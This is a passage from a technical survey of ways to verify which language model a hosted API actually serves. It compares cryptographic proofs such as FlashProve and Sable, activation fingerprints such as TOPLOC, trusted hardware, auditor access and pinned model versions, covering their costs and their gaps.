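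*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) gives a much more discouraging estimate. It reports that zkLLM needs 986 seconds to prove a 13-billion-parameter inference and 803 seconds to check it, and concludes that proving a 2,000-token reply would take about 23 days. The 803 seconds appears to be the proving time, since it is under Solberg's fifteen minutes and checking took only 2.4 seconds for the smaller Llama. The 23 days also assumes a separate proof for every token, but one proof can cover a whole reply.

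The overhead of proving is still large. FlashProve took about 72 times as much GPU time as vLLM, a common serving program, and 94 times as much at the heaviest load. Ticong notes in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that this comparison covers only prompt processing. Generating text takes more time per token, so the overhead for a complete reply should be smaller. Solberg estimates that a Sable proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as the computation and costs 6.4 cents for 4,096 tokens, or about $16 per million, twice what OpenAI charges for GPT-4.1's replies.

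### What a valid proof leaves open

FlashProve proves the output of an integer version of the model, which differs from the model that an ordinary server runs. Ticong reports that none of 192 replies from ordinary floating-point inference matched the integer model's top choice at every token.

According to Solberg, the integer model's top token differs from the 16-bit model's at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another. Even at 6.8%, if the differences are independent, fewer than one in a thousand 100-token replies would match at every token.

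A provider that wants to prove its replies this way therefore has to serve the integer model. Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B picks the same top token as the original at only 86.3% of positions. The loss in quality seems smaller than that figure suggests, since Sable's versions of two Qwen3 models scored within 2 points of the originals on a general knowledge test and a mathematics test.

By default, a FlashProve proof checks only one token of the reply. It can check every token with no measurable overhead, but only by a looser standard that allows departures from the model's top choice. It doesn't check random sampling, and it accepts a reply that the provider cut short as if it were complete. Sable checks every token, the sampling and the rule for when a reply may end.

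FlashProve also works only with mixture-of-experts models and handles at most 1,024 tokens. Mint's *What is FlashProve* notes that Anthropic has announced no plans to use it in its own products. Another company, Attestable, reports proving 53 to 77 tokens per second on a different model but has not published its code, according to Infobae.

### Secrets that a proof can leak

Proofs make logprobs unnecessary as evidence, but they can also reveal secrets. Infobae reports that FlashProve hides a model's weights but not its architecture. A provider that used it would therefore disclose its model's width, the number that OpenAI asked Carlini's group to withhold.

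Sable would expose far more of a secret model than the 2024 attack on logprobs, which took millions of queries and recovered one layer. Each proof reveals the values at 153 randomly chosen positions, out of about 4.2 million, in every column of the encoded weights. The encoding doubles the length of each column, so any half of an encoded column is enough to reconstruct the rest. Solberg calculates that about 19,000 proofs would expose every weight, and so recommends Sable only for open models.

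A missing proof can also leak information. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) points out that a provider that serves a floating-point model but proves an integer one will sometimes be unable to prove an honest reply. Whether a proof is possible depends on the model's hidden activations, so a customer who tracks which replies lack proofs gradually learns something about those activations.

Song's own design checks the floating-point computation itself. The provider commits to a record of the computation, and the proof covers a random sample of its steps. Each sampled result must lie within the normal rounding error of its operation. By default, the design tolerates errors in just under half of the computation. It would still catch a provider that sent a request to a cheaper model, because nearly every step would be wrong. Even if only half the steps were wrong, the chance that 105 random samples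 would all miss them is 1 in 2^105. Lowering the tolerance to 10% takes 691 samples in place of every 105, which makes proving about 6.6 times as much work.

Song aims to hide the model's width and number of layers as well as its weights, but leaves part of this to future work. The proof does not yet cover logprobs, so a provider could prove its text and still return altered logprobs. The design is also far from commercial use. It comes from a preprint by a single author, and proving a reply from a model with 0.6 billion parameters took 450 seconds of GPU time.

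The size of a proof can also reveal something about the model's architecture. *NanoZK* (2026) avoids this by proving each part of a layer separately, with proofs of 3.2 to 3.7 KB regardless of the model's width, though the tests only went up to a width of 768.

### Records of activations

TOPLOC, the method of Ong and colleagues, uses far fewer computing resources, but the verifier needs the model's weights. The server records a fingerprint of the hidden vector for every 32 new tokens. The fingerprint covers the 128 largest entries because rounding errors disturb them least.

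To save space, the server fits a polynomial through these entries, with the position as x and the value as y, and stores only the coefficients. With two entries, such as (2, 5) and (4, 9), the polynomial is a straight line, y = 2x + 1, so anyone who knows the positions 2 and 4 can recover both values from the coefficients 2 and 1. The real fingerprint takes 258 bytes, compared with 262 KB for the full hidden vectors of 32 tokens in Llama 3.1 8B.

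The verifier runs the model over the prompt and the finished reply, and finds the 128 largest entries. It uses the polynomial to calculate the values the server recorded at those positions, and accepts small differences from its own. Checking can be up to 100 times faster than generating, because a finished text can go through the model in one pass.

The speed figure comes from *INTELLECT-2* (2025), which describes TOPLOC in use. Untrusted computers in a decentralised network generated text for training a model, and validators checked it. The computers' operators were rewarded for valid work and penalised for invalid work. The validators could check only a random selection, since the operators did not know which texts would be checked.

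Ong and colleagues report that TOPLOC detected changes of model, prompt and precision with 100% accuracy. *DiFR* (2025) disputes this for small changes, such as storing the weights in fewer bits, because TOPLOC applies the same threshold to all models. A host that passes the TOPLOC test has probably not substituted another model, but it may have compressed the right one.

A matching fingerprint also shows only that the model has processed the text. A provider could write the reply with a cheap model, run the advertised model over it once, and hand over a genuine fingerprint. Song calls this laundering. To rule it out, the verifier must also check that the advertised model would have produced those tokens. If the tokens were sampled randomly, this check requires the server's random seed.

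The same approach works with logprobs. *DiFR* describes a method called LOGIC that uses the top 20 logprobs at selected positions as the fingerprint. An API that returns 20 logprobs already gives customers this fingerprint, but they can't recompute it for a closed model because they don't have the weights.

The lighter protocol in *Towards Verifiable AI* doesn't require a full copy of the weights. The client holds a commitment to the model and checks the activations along one path through the network, which takes about 12 milliseconds. But each 3.4 MB proof must include the weights on that path, so the protocol doesn't suit secret models either.

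### Hardware that reports what it loaded

A trusted execution environment is a part of a computer that the hardware isolates from the rest, including the operating system. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) explains how a remote party can check what software such an environment has loaded. When the server starts, the hardware measures the loaded software and signs the measurement with a key that the manufacturer vouches for. The remote party checks the signature and compares the measurement with the expected one.

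This identifies the software, but to identify the model, the measured software must also check a hash of the weights before loading them. It must then tie its replies to the machine, for example by signing them with a key that never leaves the isolated environment.

The overhead is small. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and Mettaz, 2025) found that Nvidia's H100 chips lost 4% to 8% of their throughput. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) reports an overhead of less than 7% for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and almost none for one with 70 billion.

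Customers can do this check without the weights, but they must trust the chip maker's keys, its firmware and the chip's resistance to attack. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* points out that Nvidia excludes sophisticated physical attacks from the threats its H100 protects against. This matters because, although such chips are usually meant to protect a customer's data from whoever runs the machine, a provider that wants to deceive its customers may own the machine and have all the time it needs to tamper with it. Song adds that the method depends on particular GPUs and doesn't extend to Google's TPU chips, which Anthropic uses for some of its Claude traffic.

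The companies that have described such systems mainly want to protect data. Anthropic says its work on confidential inference is meant to protect its model weights from theft and to prove that user data stays private. In the scheme it published with Pattern Labs in June 2025, a security chip measures every stage of a server's start-up, and a key server releases keys only if the measurements match. Anthropic called this a sketch. According to noze, Google's Private AI Compute checks its servers against "internal reference values". Both companies check their own machines, and customers learn little about which model those machines run.

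### Access for vetted auditors

A provider of a closed model could give full logits or weights to a few vetted auditors instead of giving logprobs to everyone. With full logits, an auditor could compare a single output with the model's image. With the weights, the auditor could recompute fingerprints, which would also reveal hidden changes to earlier layers. The public would learn nothing new about the model, as in the proposal to deposit its ellipse with a trusted third party. But the auditor would have to protect the weights or work on the provider's computers. To recompute a real reply, the auditor would also have to see the customer's text and any hidden prompt.

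An auditor's special access doesn't by itself show what customers get, because the provider could recognize the auditor's requests and treat them differently, as it could with a customer's monitoring queries. *Committed SAE-Feature Traces for Audited-Session Substitution Detection in Hosted LLMs* (Liu, 2026) describes this problem for methods that send test prompts. It proposes making the provider commit to a record of each reply before it learns which parts the verifier will examine.

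The same order of steps would work with activation fingerprints. The provider could send every customer a hash of the fingerprint with the reply, and show the fingerprint itself only to an auditor. If the provider used a cheaper model for 1% of replies, an auditor who checked 300 randomly chosen replies would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one substitution. This scheme is an inference from the two methods, and the auditor would still need to rule out laundering.

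Help Net Security observes that an outside evaluator has no way to confirm that the model it tested is the one being served. The same problem affects the outside evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI committed in September 2026 to embedding in their companies, and the European Commission, which has had the power to evaluate general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. Tests inside a company show how the tested model behaves, while testers using the public API learn only how it responded to them that day. Embedded evaluators are better placed to confirm which model is served, but only if they may also inspect the servers that answer customers.

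Participants in the *AViD Workshop 2026* saw proofs of which model version is running as a practical way to connect evaluations with the model in use. An evaluator could require a proof for each test answer and publish the results with the model's commitment. At FlashProve's speed, one GPU could prove 1,000 answers of 1,024 tokens each in about 2.6 hours.

After that, the provider could prove only a small share of customers' replies, as long as the customers chose which ones. Proving one reply in a hundred would cut the extra GPU time from 72 times that of ordinary prompt processing to about 0.7 times. According to noze, logs are what companies can show an auditor today, and Amazon's Bedrock doesn't record requests unless the customer turns logging on.

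### Pinned versions and change notices

Some providers sell dated versions of a model, such as version 0125 of gpt-3.5-turbo, so customers can keep using the same one. They may also announce changes, as Together AI did when it redirected requests for a Mistral model. Customers mostly have to take these promises on trust, because their own monitoring can't reveal the cause of a change. A signed receipt that names the version adds little, because Song describes it as "a statement by the party whose cheating we want to detect".

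Pinning a model version may also guarantee less than customers expect. For example, a promise to keep the weights fixed would not have prevented the faults in Claude's service in August 2025.

A public commitment makes such a promise checkable, because a proof for a changed model fails against the old value. FlashProve's commitment covers the weights. Sable's published values cover the weights, the rounding rules and the lookup tables, and each proof also includes the temperature, the maximum length and the tokens that end a reply. Sable's check fails unless the customer sees the entire input, including any system prompt. Song's identifier also covers hidden prompts and the sampling rule without revealing them. A provider that changed any of these would need a new identifier, so it could not make the change without notice.

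Customers need to get the value from somewhere other than the server they are checking, because a dishonest server could supply one that fits its cheaper model. Solberg has them take it from a public registry, and anyone can recompute the value for an open model. For a closed model, an unchanged value shows only that the provider still runs the model it committed to. Customers would need a trusted evaluator to confirm that this is the model the provider advertises.
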